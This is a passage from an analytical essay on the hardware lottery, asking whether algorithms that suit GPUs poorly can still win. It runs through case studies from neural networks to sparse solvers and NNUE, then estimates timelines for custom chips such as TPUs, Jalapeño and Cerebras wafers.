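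Hooker admits that the evidence is limited, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Some suggested examples of methods held back by hardware are also unconvincing. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining many words together instead of writing them one at a time. But text diffusion models are usually transformers, and working on many words at once suits a GPU well, so the chips are unlikely to be the reason if these models lose.

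### Neural networks before and after GPUs

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. But CPUs were too slow at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers, and most of the field took no interest until AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

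The first large speedups came from gaming hardware. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Sparse coding, which describes each input with a few active features, ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

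A year later, Cireşan and colleagues trained a big but otherwise ordinary network with the standard learning algorithm. *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports an error of 0.35 percent, a record at the time. Their graphics card ran the main training steps about 40 times faster than a CPU. The largest network, with 12 million weights, trained for about five days and would have needed roughly half a year without the card.

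AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs in 2012. In that year's image recognition contest, its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Also in 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. Hooker writes that another team did the same job a year later with four GPUs and two CPU cores, but that team's abstract reports a smaller reduction in hardware, to three GPU machines for a network of that size.

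These speedups probably exaggerate how much better the GPU was. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), engineers at Intel, which makes CPUs and so had an interest in the result, carefully tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both chips and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. Some of the 70-fold speedup may therefore have come from slow CPU code, although a researcher in 2009 had to use the code that existed.

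The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* says that neural networks had to wait for large datasets as well as chips, and ImageNet didn't appear until 2009. The digits are a cleaner test of whether hardware was the obstacle, because Cireşan's team used a collection from the 1990s and made extra training images by distorting the originals. Mainly the speed of the computer had changed since then, so in this case poor hardware does seem to have held back a method that already worked.

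### Transformers and LSTMs

GPUs helped neural networks in general, but some more than others. An LSTM can't process a token until it has finished with the one before. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, each layer takes 1,000 steps in order, while a transformer in training processes all 1,000 positions at the same time.

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how much the waiting can slow training. They removed the parts of the LSTM that make each step depend on the previous result. On passages of 512 tokens, a training step with the new version was 235 times faster. A bigger batch would probably have narrowed the gap by giving the GPU more to do at each step of the ordinary LSTM.

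Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and compared it with Google's LSTM translation system. The smaller of their two transformers scored 27.3 on a standard test of English–German translation, against 24.6 for the LSTM system, with about a seventh of the training compute. The team estimated compute by multiplying training time by the assumed speed of the chips, so the sevenfold saving combines fewer operations with less time when the chips sat idle.

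The MIT-led ablation study separated algorithmic efficiency from hardware fit by counting operations, and the transformer still needed 8 to 29 times fewer than the LSTM, with larger savings at larger scale. By the crossover calculation based on that study, a transformer with a 30-fold hardware penalty would have overtaken the LSTM at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Vaswani's smaller model used about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly twice that. The transformer might well have won on unfavourable chips if someone had been patient enough to train one that large, so it is a weaker example of a hardware lottery than people often suppose.

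Recurrence, the LSTM's method of carrying a running memory from word to word, has since returned in a form that GPUs can process in parallel. Three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next, a 2025 language model from Alibaba, use this form.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are the closest example of a challenger that runs badly on modern chips. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed them for computer vision in 2017. Small groups of units, called capsules, each describe one part of an object, including the part's position and angle. In 2018 a newer version made 45 percent fewer errors than the best earlier method on a small collection of photographs of toys. Nobody had shown a comparable gain on a large collection such as ImageNet.

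Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes two Google researchers' attempt to make capsules run fast. An ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers and adds up the results, while a capsule convolution does the same with small matrices, as *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) also explains. GPU software gets its speed from a short list of routines that experts have tuned by hand, and this calculation wasn't on the list, even though it seems well suited to a GPU.

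One way around the problem was to have a compiler generate new GPU code. Barham and Isard tested this on an ordinary convolution, where they knew what speed to expect. One tool searched for an hour and produced code 8 times slower than expected. Another beat a hand-written program after 17 minutes, but that was for a single routine, and a whole model contains many.

The other way was to rearrange the calculation until the existing routines could handle it. This was the fastest option, but the program had to copy about 100 times more data than necessary. If copying took up nearly all the running time, the program could run almost 100 times slower than it would without the extra copying. Barham and Isard didn't measure the slowdown for the whole program. Some of the slowdown came from missing software. The later paper on capsule convolutions reported a fourfold speedup from custom code on the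 same kind of chip.

Capsule networks might have failed even on better chips. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter and colleagues found that many capsules stop contributing as the network gets deeper, because the training signal reaching them fades. Researchers solved a similar problem in ordinary deep networks after many quick experiments, and they might have solved it for capsules too if each experiment had been quick. We can't tell whether the chips held back a good method or only made a bad one slower to test.

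### How mixture-of-experts models were adapted

Mixture-of-experts networks, an idea from 1991, also fit GPUs badly at first, but their designers found ways to improve the fit. Each token goes through only a few of the network's blocks, called experts, so the network can have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token.

Mixture-of-experts layers make it harder to keep a GPU busy because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. In a layer with 256 experts where each token goes to 8 of them, an expert gets on average one token in 32. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per weight matrix to keep its matrix units busy, so the batch has to contain about 10,000. Some experts also get too many tokens while others are idle, and if the experts are on different chips, the tokens have to be sent between chips.

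Shazeer and colleagues made the first large version work in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). They spread the experts over many GPUs, let each expert receive tokens from all of them, and penalized the network during training for overusing some experts. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert and giving every expert a fixed number of slots for tokens. Tokens that arrived after an expert's slots were full skipped the layer. Fixing the number of slots is slightly wasteful, but it keeps the matrices a fixed size. The model trained up to seven times faster than a comparable dense one on the same hardware.

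Software then made some of these compromises unnecessary. *MegaBlocks* (Gale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GPU code for experts with unequal numbers of tokens, so no token had to skip a layer. The code trained mixture-of-experts models up to 40 percent faster than the leading library of the time.

Little of the penalty remains in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reports pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. By the 6ND formula, counting only the active weights, that comes to 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. A dense model at 40 percent would be only 1.15 times faster per operation. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. A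 dense model that reached 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would be about 2.3 times faster per operation.

This success required keeping the sparsity coarse, and DeepSeek even limited how many machines each token could be sent to. An algorithm that needs to switch individual connections on and off can't use sparsity this coarse.

### Solvers that win at less than 1 percent of peak

Scientific computing offers the best evidence that a method can win easily despite fitting the hardware poorly. To simulate heat flowing through a block of metal, an engineer divides the block into a grid of points and writes an equation for each point, relating its temperature to those of its 26 nearest neighbours. A grid with 100 points on each side has a million unknown temperatures, so the equations form a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. Only about 27 entries in each row are not zero.

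A sparse solver stores and processes only those entries. HPCG, a supercomputer benchmark, measures how fast a machine runs such a solver. An older benchmark, HPL, measures how fast it solves equations whose matrix is full. The table combines the HPCG scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with the HPL scores and peak speeds in its main ranking, *June 2026* (2026).

| Supercomputer | Dense solver, share of peak | Sparse solver, share of peak | Dense speed ÷ sparse speed |
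|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 80% | 0.8% | 100 |
| El Capitan (US) | 64% | 0.6% | 104 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 82% | 3.0% | 28 |
| Frontier (US) | 66% | 0.7% | 96 |
| Aurora (US) | 51% | 0.3% | 180 |

The roofline explains these low figures. For each non-zero entry, the program does two operations but has to fetch an 8-byte number and usually a 4-byte index, or six bytes per operation. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so it can do at most 0.56 TFLOP/s, which is 0.8 percent of its 67 TFLOP/s peak for 64-bit numbers. In the November 2025 HPCG results, machines with H100s achieved 0.4 to 1.0 percent.

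Machines with Nvidia's newer B200 achieved 2.5 to 2.9 percent of their peak speed. The B200 has much faster memory than the H100 but slower 64-bit arithmetic, so its percentage is higher partly because its peak is lower. A Japanese machine with processors designed for high memory bandwidth had the highest percentage on the list, at 5.6 percent.

Engineers accept this because the alternatives need so many more operations. Suppose the grid has n points on each side. The conjugate gradient method, on which HPCG is based, starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. A round takes about 64 operations per point, and a simple heat problem needs roughly 5n rounds to reduce the error by a factor of a million. That makes

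sparse operations ≈ 64 × n³ × 5n = 320n⁴

A fair comparison for the sparse method is a solver that uses only a band of the matrix, since no sensible engineer would solve the equations as a full dense matrix. If the points are numbered row by row, all the non-zero entries lie within about n² places of the matrix's diagonal, so a program can treat that band as dense and ignore everything outside it. This runs well on matrix hardware and takes about n⁷ operations, which is n³ ÷ 320 times as many as the sparse method. Solving the full dense matrix would take about 0.67n⁹ operations, which for 100 points a side is 21 million times as many as the sparse method.

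| Points per side | Banded dense method (operations) | Sparse method (operations) | Gain | Net advantage after a 100-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^7 | 3.2 × 10^6 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 3.4 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^8 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 3,100 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 3.1 million | 31,000 |

The dense method is faster on a tiny grid, but the sparse method wins once the grid has more than about 32 points a side. On a grid of a billion points, its 100-fold penalty hardly matters. That is why governments run programs at under 1 percent of peak speed on supercomputers that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

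### Strassen's algorithm and slow-growing gains

Strassen's algorithm has the same kind of advantage in theory, but the advantage grows far too slowly. To multiply two large matrices, a program can cut each one into four blocks and multiply the blocks. The standard method takes eight block multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, with some extra additions. This reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7, or about 1.14. Applying the method again inside each block reduces it by another factor of 1.14, and so on.

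Additions use each number only once, so the speed of memory limits them. On an H100, a straightforward program with 16-bit numbers has to do 18 block additions, which move about 27n² bytes for matrices of n rows. The saved multiplications amount to 0.25n³ operations. If the matrix units normally run at 700 TFLOP/s, the time saved exceeds the time lost only when

n > (27 × 700) ÷ (0.25 × 3.35) ≈ 23,000

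Most layers in language models are narrower than that. Cleverer code can do the additions while the numbers are already on the chip. *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020) reports a speedup of up to 1.11 times on an older Nvidia GPU, and the speedup began at only 1,536 rows. Applying the method twice gave 1.19 times, out of a possible 1.31. But these tests used the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Matrix units finish the multiplications so quickly that the additions take up a larger share of the time.

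Strassen's gain is unlimited in theory because it grows with every level of recursion, but a tenfold gain takes about 17 levels. If the smallest blocks have 1,000 rows, the full matrix has 131 million rows, and storing it in 16-bit numbers takes 34 petabytes. Strassen's gain grows roughly as the matrix's width to the power 0.19, while the sparse solver's gain over the banded method grows as the cube of the grid's width. To make up for a 100-fold penalty, the sparse solver's grid has to be only 4.6 times as wide as it would be with no penalty, but Strassen's matrix would have to be more than 20 billion times as wide.

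### Algorithms that suit a different chip

In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give another example of a large algorithmic gain, the k-d tree, which finds the points in a collection that are closest to a given one. It repeatedly divides space in two, so a search can ignore most of the collection. They say it brought a speedup similar to that from decades of better hardware. With a million points, halving the collection 20 times leaves a single candidate, whereas a direct search would make a million comparisons.

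A search for the closest neighbour can skip most regions of space in three dimensions, but not in hundreds. A close neighbour could then lie in so many directions that the search has to look in nearly every region, and the gain disappears. Modern AI systems usually represent a document or an image as hundreds of numbers. The best way to search them exactly is often to compare the query with every item, which a GPU can do very fast as a matrix multiplication. A gain proved for one kind of problem may therefore not hold for another.

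The chess program Stockfish doesn't use a GPU. It examines tens of millions of positions a second, and the scores it has just found determine which position it examines next, so it can't stop to collect a large batch for a GPU. DeepMind's AlphaZero ran a large neural network on specialized chips, but examined only about 60,000 positions a second.

In 2018 the programmer Yu Nasu designed a network called NNUE for CPU programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish adopted it in 2020. In that version, the first layer had 41,024 on-off inputs and 256 outputs for each player. Each input stood for a combination of the king's square with another piece's type and square, so no more than 30 could be on at once. Calculating the layer as a dense matrix would take 10.5 million multiply-and-add steps. But a normal move only switches one input off and another on, so Stockfish subtracts 256 numbers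 from its previous result and adds 256 others. That takes 512 operations, about 20,000 times fewer. Stockfish has to recalculate the whole layer for a player only when that player's king moves.

The network made Stockfish much stronger. Its developers said the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the old one. Stockfish also beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in the next final of the main computer-chess tournament.

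NNUE is sparse and updates only what has changed, much like the spiking networks that run so poorly on GPUs. It succeeded partly because it suited the CPU, another cheap and common chip. Stockfish's developers still train the network on GPUs, and they trained later versions on positions evaluated by Leela, which runs on GPUs.

### What the cases support

| Method | Gain in operations | Fit to the chips | Delay | Outcome |
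|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks on GPUs | None, same operations | 2.5 to 70 times faster than on CPUs | 23 years, partly for lack of data | Won |
| Transformers | 8 to 29 over LSTMs, growing | Far better than LSTMs | A year or two | Won |
| Capsule networks | Unknown | Poor, never fully measured | – | Lost |
| Mixture of experts | About 2, by the MIT-led study's figure | Penalty now about 1 to 2 | 7 years from the first large version to DeepSeek-V3 | Won after redesign |
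| Sparse solvers | Thousands to millions | Penalty of about 28 to 180 | None due to the chips | Won |
| Strassen's algorithm | 1.14 per level | Somewhat worse than ordinary multiplication | More than 50 years so far | Rarely used |
| NNUE | About 20,000 in its first layer | Suits CPUs, not GPUs | About 2 years | Won |

In these cases, a gain that grows quickly with the size of the problem outweighs a constant hardware penalty, but a modest gain usually doesn't. Mixture of experts won with a modest gain only because its designers removed most of the penalty. For a learning algorithm, the gain has to grow quickly over the range of training runs that people can afford.

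The historical record probably makes hardware penalties look easier to overcome than they are. Suppose twenty methods each had a 100-fold efficiency gain and a 30-fold hardware penalty, and researchers gave up on ten of them because the first programs were so slow. Those ten would leave only a few forgotten papers, so a historian would find ten successes and hardly any failures. The cases can show that a method with a large gain can win despite a hardware penalty, but not how often this happens.

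When a forgotten idea is revived, we can see how long hardware delayed it. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, an excellent way to correct errors in transmitted data. Decoding them took too much computation for the machines of the time, and most engineers forgot about them until the 1990s. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use them, so, like neural networks, they succeeded after a delay of decades. This sample, too, leaves out ideas that nobody ever revived.

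Pruned networks, which drop individual connections that contribute little, are a useful check because researchers kept working on them while chips were still unsuitable. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips, or specialized code, would end the disadvantage for such methods. Six years later, the team from Sakana AI and Nvidia wrote code for a related kind of irregular sparsity, and it made their largest transformer only about 20 percent faster. Chipmakers knew about the problem and had good reason to solve it, but so far they have done so only for regular patterns of sparsity.

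The sparse solver also had an advantage that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to have. Anyone can calculate its gain on paper before writing a program, and can easily check the program's answer by testing whether the temperatures satisfy the equations. An engineer who is sure of a 3,000-fold gain will accept a 100-fold penalty and pay someone to write good code.

Researchers have to train a new learning algorithm to find out how well it learns, and the hardware penalty slows those trials too. If the estimates of the brain's computation are roughly right, a brain-like algorithm could gain enough efficiency to win, as sparse solvers did. But so far the evidence for that gain is more like the evidence for capsule networks in 2018 than the evidence for sparse solvers.

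Cireşan's team could make their case without a theory by beating published scores on a public set of digits with one gaming card. A new algorithm that could do the same on a few GPUs, despite running poorly on them, would avoid most of the trouble that capsule networks ran into. If it needed a thousand GPUs to show good results, someone would have to pay for them before seeing evidence that it worked.

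## How quickly custom chips could remove the penalty

Once developers have shown that an algorithm works well on GPUs, they can have a chip made for it. Google did this for neural networks in 15 months, although three to four years is more typical. How much of the penalty the chip removes depends largely on where it stores its data.

### From an algorithm to a working chip

A chip designed for one kind of work is called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). Its designers first decide on the architecture, which includes the arithmetic units, the amount of memory, and how data moves between them. They then describe every circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code and run simulations to look for mistakes. This checking, called verification, takes up to 70 percent of the effort on some projects, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. Software then turns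 the code into a layout of billions of transistors and wires, which the team sends to the factory in a step called tape-out.

The factory builds the chip in layers, using a set of patterned masks that can cost tens of millions of dollars. If the chip has a serious mistake, the company has to pay for new masks and wait several more months. Synopsys (2025), which sells design software, reports that at least 58 percent of ASICs needed such a "respin" in 2024. The finished chip is then packaged with its memory, and engineers test it and write software for it.

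A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that getting from RTL code to tape-out used to take 18 months to two years of that time. That leaves 6 to 12 months for the architecture. The table compares these times with those for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. The usual times for the last two stages are rough estimates.

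| Stage | Usual time (months) | Jalapeño (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6–12 | 7 |
| Logic design, verification and layout, up to tape-out | 18–24 | 9 |
| Fabrication and packaging | 4–6 | 6 |
| Testing, software and any respin | 6–12 | 7 (planned) |
| Total to first use | 34–54 | 29 |

The Jalapeño column combines several accounts. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of the project to mid-2024 and tape-out to about 16 months later. *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (Infobae, 2026) gives nine months from the first RTL code to tape-out and says that the first chips came back in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) advertised this nine-month project as probably the fastest of its kind, but the nine months exclude most of the architecture work and everything after tape-out.

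### How long other projects took

Google's first TPU is the best case on record. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. The chip was simple, mostly a grid of 65,536 small multipliers, and the factory process was already mature. But it could only run networks that had already been trained. Google's first TPU that could also train networks came in 2017, two years after the original entered service.

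Bitcoin mining went from GPUs to custom chips in about two and a half years. Miners earn coins by applying a fixed formula to one input after another until a result falls below a limit. They moved from CPUs to GPUs in 2010, to reprogrammable chips in 2011 and to the first ASICs in January 2013. Those first ASIC machines made about 100 times as many attempts per second as a good graphics card, even though small companies designed them for an outdated manufacturing process. The formula hadn't changed since 2009 and needed almost no memory. A faster machine also earned money from its first day.

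Custom chips helped much less with Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. Its designers wanted to keep ASICs out, so they made each mining attempt fetch about 8 kilobytes from scattered places in a table of more than a gigabyte. The leading maker of mining chips released a dedicated machine in 2018, three years after Ethereum's launch. It mined about as fast as six graphics cards and used about as much electricity as they did. A brain-like algorithm that fetches roughly a byte for every operation resembles Ethereum's formula far more than Bitcoin's.

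Taalas, a Toronto start-up, is one of three recent companies that have designed chips for the incumbent approach. It builds the weights of one finished language model permanently into the chip. Taalas claims that its first product generates about 17,000 tokens per second, roughly nine times as many as the previous speed leader, though AI Central's *Hardwired* noted in March 2026 that nobody had published independent tests. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months because only some of the metal layers change between models, according to etn.se's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*. Those two months don't include the two years or more that Taalas spent developing the rest of the chip. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's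 the Bet* (2026).

This approach could make a trained challenger cheap to run, but it can't be used to train one because the weights can't change. For the same reason, it would be a poor fit for a brain-like system if the system's main appeal were that it kept learning during use.

Etched set out to build a chip that runs only transformers. Etched (2026) says it had a working chip less than three years after its first funding and has signed more than $1 billion in contracts. The models it lists include Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so the finished design seems broader than the original plan. ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса* reports that Etched planned to ship its first racks in summer 2026 and is aiming for gigawatt scale in 2027.

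In OpenAI's own tests, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of those tests, think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison. By their figures, Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as one of the Blackwell systems. OpenAI expects small deployments of Jalapeño in late 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't meant for training.

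The modest gain isn't surprising, since GPUs already suit the incumbent. A challenger that runs at 1 percent of the incumbent's speed on a GPU could gain much more from a chip designed for it.

### Why memory decides how much a custom chip helps

Jalapeño can read 15.4 TB/s from its memory, less than the 19.2 TB/s of a Rubin GPU. Both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. If an algorithm does one operation per byte, a custom chip with the same kind of memory will spend nearly all its time waiting for data, just as a GPU does. Better circuits could still help, for example by working with smaller numbers or packing scattered data more tightly.

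To remove most of the penalty, a chip has to keep its data in memory built into the processor. Cerebras sells such a chip, which takes up a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes. Unlike Taalas's chip, it can train networks. Cerebras claims a memory bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, about 6,300 times that of an H100. A challenger that does one operation per byte read from memory could therefore run at 21,000 TFLOP/s. The incumbent gets about 39,600 TFLOP/s on 100 H100s, so if the Cerebras chip cost as much as those 100 H100s, the challenger's penalty per dollar would be only a factor of about 2.

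That would be a very large improvement without waiting for a new chip, but the wafer has little memory for its price. The 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allows for a person's knowledge would need three wafers, and Cannell's 10 terabytes would need about 230. Exchanging spikes also slowed the IPUs that simulated a patch of cortex, even though they too keep memory beside every core, so memory bandwidth isn't the only obstacle.

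### Could existing brain-inspired chips shorten the wait?

Research groups have built several brain-inspired chips. The figures in the table come from the chips' makers and from researchers who work with them.

| | Loihi 2 (Intel) | SpiNNaker 2 (Dresden and Manchester) | NorthPole (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | Spiking networks | Whatever its 152 small processor cores can run | Finished neural networks with 2- to 8-bit numbers |
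| Can it learn? | Yes, with local rules | Yes | No |
| Memory per chip | About 25 megabytes | 19 megabytes, plus 2 gigabytes beside the chip | 224 megabytes |
| Largest language model reported | 370 million weights | A small recurrent network | 8 billion weights, over dozens of chips |
| Reported result | Up to 3 times the throughput of transformers on a small GPU, with half the energy | Predicts text about as well as an LSTM | 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU of similar technology |

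Intel's largest Loihi machine, Hala Point, is fast enough on paper to match a brain, but it stores far too few connections. Intel says its 1,152 chips can process up to 3.8 × 10^14 spikes at synapses per second, and a brain needs 10^13 to 10^14 by Carlsmith's lower count of synapses. The machine draws no more than 2.6 kilowatts. It can store only 128 billion connections, so holding the brain's 10^14 would take nearly 800 such machines, or 900,000 chips.

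The SpiNNaker 2 machine in Dresden, by contrast, has about 35,000 chips with a total of about 70 terabytes of memory, enough even for Cannell's estimate. Researchers can also program its cores with almost any learning rule. But most of the memory is outside the chips, and the cores are slow.

NorthPole's design would be the most useful to copy if it supported learning. In 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that uses 30 kilowatts and has a combined bandwidth of 3,700 TB/s. That is about 25 times the bandwidth per watt of an H100, even though NorthPole is made with much older technology.

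None of the three designs could replace a GPU cluster soon, because few copies exist and nobody has used them to train anything near the size of a leading model. They would be more useful for trying out a new algorithm. A team that started from one of them might also save most of the 6 to 12 months that designing an architecture usually takes.

### FPGAs as a stopgap

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the reprogrammable chips that Bitcoin miners used in 2011, contain a large grid of small circuits with adjustable connections. Developers can load a new design in hours instead of waiting for a factory to make a chip. Because of this flexibility, a circuit on an FPGA typically occupies 20 to 40 times as much silicon as the same circuit in an ASIC and runs three to four times slower. An FPGA is therefore 60 to 160 times slower than an ASIC with the same area of silicon, which would cancel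 most or all of a challenger's expected gain from leaving GPUs.

The FPGAs with the fastest memory read about 0.8 TB/s, a quarter of the H100's bandwidth, so an algorithm limited by main memory would run about four times slower on one than on an H100. An FPGA could beat a GPU if everything the algorithm needs fits into the few dozen megabytes of memory on the chip, which might be enough for a small experiment. Even in Bitcoin mining, a typical FPGA was slower than a good graphics card, but miners bought FPGAs because they used much less electricity.

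Chip companies use FPGAs mainly to prototype ASICs. Engineers load a chip's design onto a set of FPGAs, look for mistakes, and start writing software months before the chip arrives.

### What has to happen before anyone orders a chip

Chip designers need an algorithm that has stopped changing. Suppose there's a 3 percent chance each month that researchers will improve the algorithm in a way the planned chip can't handle. The chance that the design is still useful after a 30-month project is 0.97^30, or 40 percent, compared with 63 percent after a 15-month project. A brain-like algorithm would probably change much faster than that in its first years.

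The alternative is to design for a family of algorithms. Ho says OpenAI kept Jalapeño programmable, and *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that within two months the team had three models from outside the original plan running well. A chip for challenger algorithms could likewise support scattered memory access and local weight changes in general, instead of one particular learning rule. It would be somewhat slower than a chip for a single algorithm, but designers could begin before anyone knew the algorithm's final details.

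Somebody also has to pay for the design before there are any chips to sell. If a custom chip makes the algorithm r times cheaper to run, it pays for itself when

planned spending on GPUs > design cost ÷ (1 − 1/r)

Synopsys says that a chip design on the newest factory processes can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. With r equal to 10, a $500 million design would be justified only if the developers planned to spend at least $556 million on GPUs. That would cover about 13 full-length training runs at $42 million each, the cost that follows from Carlsmith's central estimate, so the algorithm would probably have to succeed on GPUs first. Older processes are much cheaper. Taalas says it spent about $30 million on its first chip, with a team of 24, and at that price a single full-length run would justify the design.

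Makers of unusual chips tend to move towards supporting the dominant kind of model when they lack customers. Extropic builds chips whose circuits switch at random with adjustable odds, and it hopes that new kinds of models will eventually be developed for them. Its *Z1T* (2026) nevertheless presents transformer-like models for its chip, because current demand is for transformers. The company claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs.

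The last obstacle is supply, because very few factories make the most advanced chips. Large customers reserve much of the output in advance, along with the capacity for packaging chips together with HBM. Ho and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent about two years visiting factories to ask for more, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. In August 2026, the chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, said the memory shortage would last through 2030.

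The shortage would hardly affect a first machine. Even 230 wafers are a tiny order for a factory that processes tens of thousands a month, and a chip with all its memory on board needs no HBM. A fleet to rival the incumbent's would be much harder to build. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install about 10 gigawatts of custom chips, and The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026) projects that, even with OpenAI's funding, this will take from 2026 to 2029.

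### How much time AI-assisted design could save

AI has already improved parts of chips. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models shrank the logic in Jalapeño's matrix unit by about 10 percent and in another unit by about 13 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14 percent in power, speed and size on parts of an AMD GPU, and said the models had made about a year's progress in under five months. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these figures apply to individual blocks, not to whole chips.

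For a challenger, saving time matters more than making a circuit slightly smaller. Jalapeño took nine months from RTL code to tape-out instead of 18 to 24, but AI was only part of the reason. Ho's team was also very experienced and avoided risky technologies such as stacking circuits. The last checks before tape-out still relied on standard tools. A second version of the chip improved performance per watt by up to 25 percent, which suggests that the first design had left a lot of room for improvement. Ho won't promise that the next chip will also take nine months.

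AI may help most with software. On one attention routine, OpenAI's models raised Jalapeño's speed from 0.31 to 88.94 percent of the theoretical limit in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. Missing software was a large part of what held capsule networks back, and a company with a new chip would once have needed many specialists and months of work to write it. A challenger's developers would already have a GPU version of their program, so an AI system could keep checking its faster code against that version's results.

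Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, thinks chip development could shrink to a third of today's time. It now takes 44 months at the middle of the usual range, including about five for fabrication and packaging. If AI cut everything else to a third, the total would be about 18 months. The factory would then be the main limit on further cuts, because a wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps in order.

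### Three timetables

The estimates below measure time from an algorithm's first convincing results on GPUs. A "first cluster" means one large enough for a full-length training run, and a "large fleet" means one that could compete with the incumbent's.

| Months needed for | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm to settle | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| Architecture and design, up to tape-out | 9 | 16 | 30 |
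| Fabrication and packaging | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing, software and any respin | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| First cluster, total | 15 | 39 | 75 |
| Expansion to a large fleet | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Large fleet, total | 24 | 54 | 105 |

The fast timetable is as short as Google's for its first TPU. It assumes that the algorithm needs no further changes, that the designers adapt an existing architecture with memory on the chip, that the first version of the chip works, and that a wealthy backer has already reserved factory capacity. Each assumption is plausible, but all four are unlikely to hold together.

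In the central timetable, design is as fast as it was for Jalapeño, with similar help from AI. Testing takes a month longer than OpenAI planned, because more than half of ASICs need a respin and a chip that trains models is harder to get right than one that only runs them. In the slow timetable, the algorithm keeps changing for two years, design takes as long as it did before AI helped, and the chip needs at least one respin. Shortages of memory and packaging then delay the fleet.

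A team that waited for its chip would usually lose ground. If the chip cut the penalty from 100-fold to 5-fold, the challenger would gain a factor of 20, but an incumbent that improves threefold a year would gain a factor of about 36 over the central timetable's 39 months. The incumbent would gain only a factor of 4 over the fast timetable's 15 months. Developers who can't count on the fast timetable would do better to keep training on GPUs while someone else designs the chip.

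## How much computing power existing GPUs would give the new algorithm

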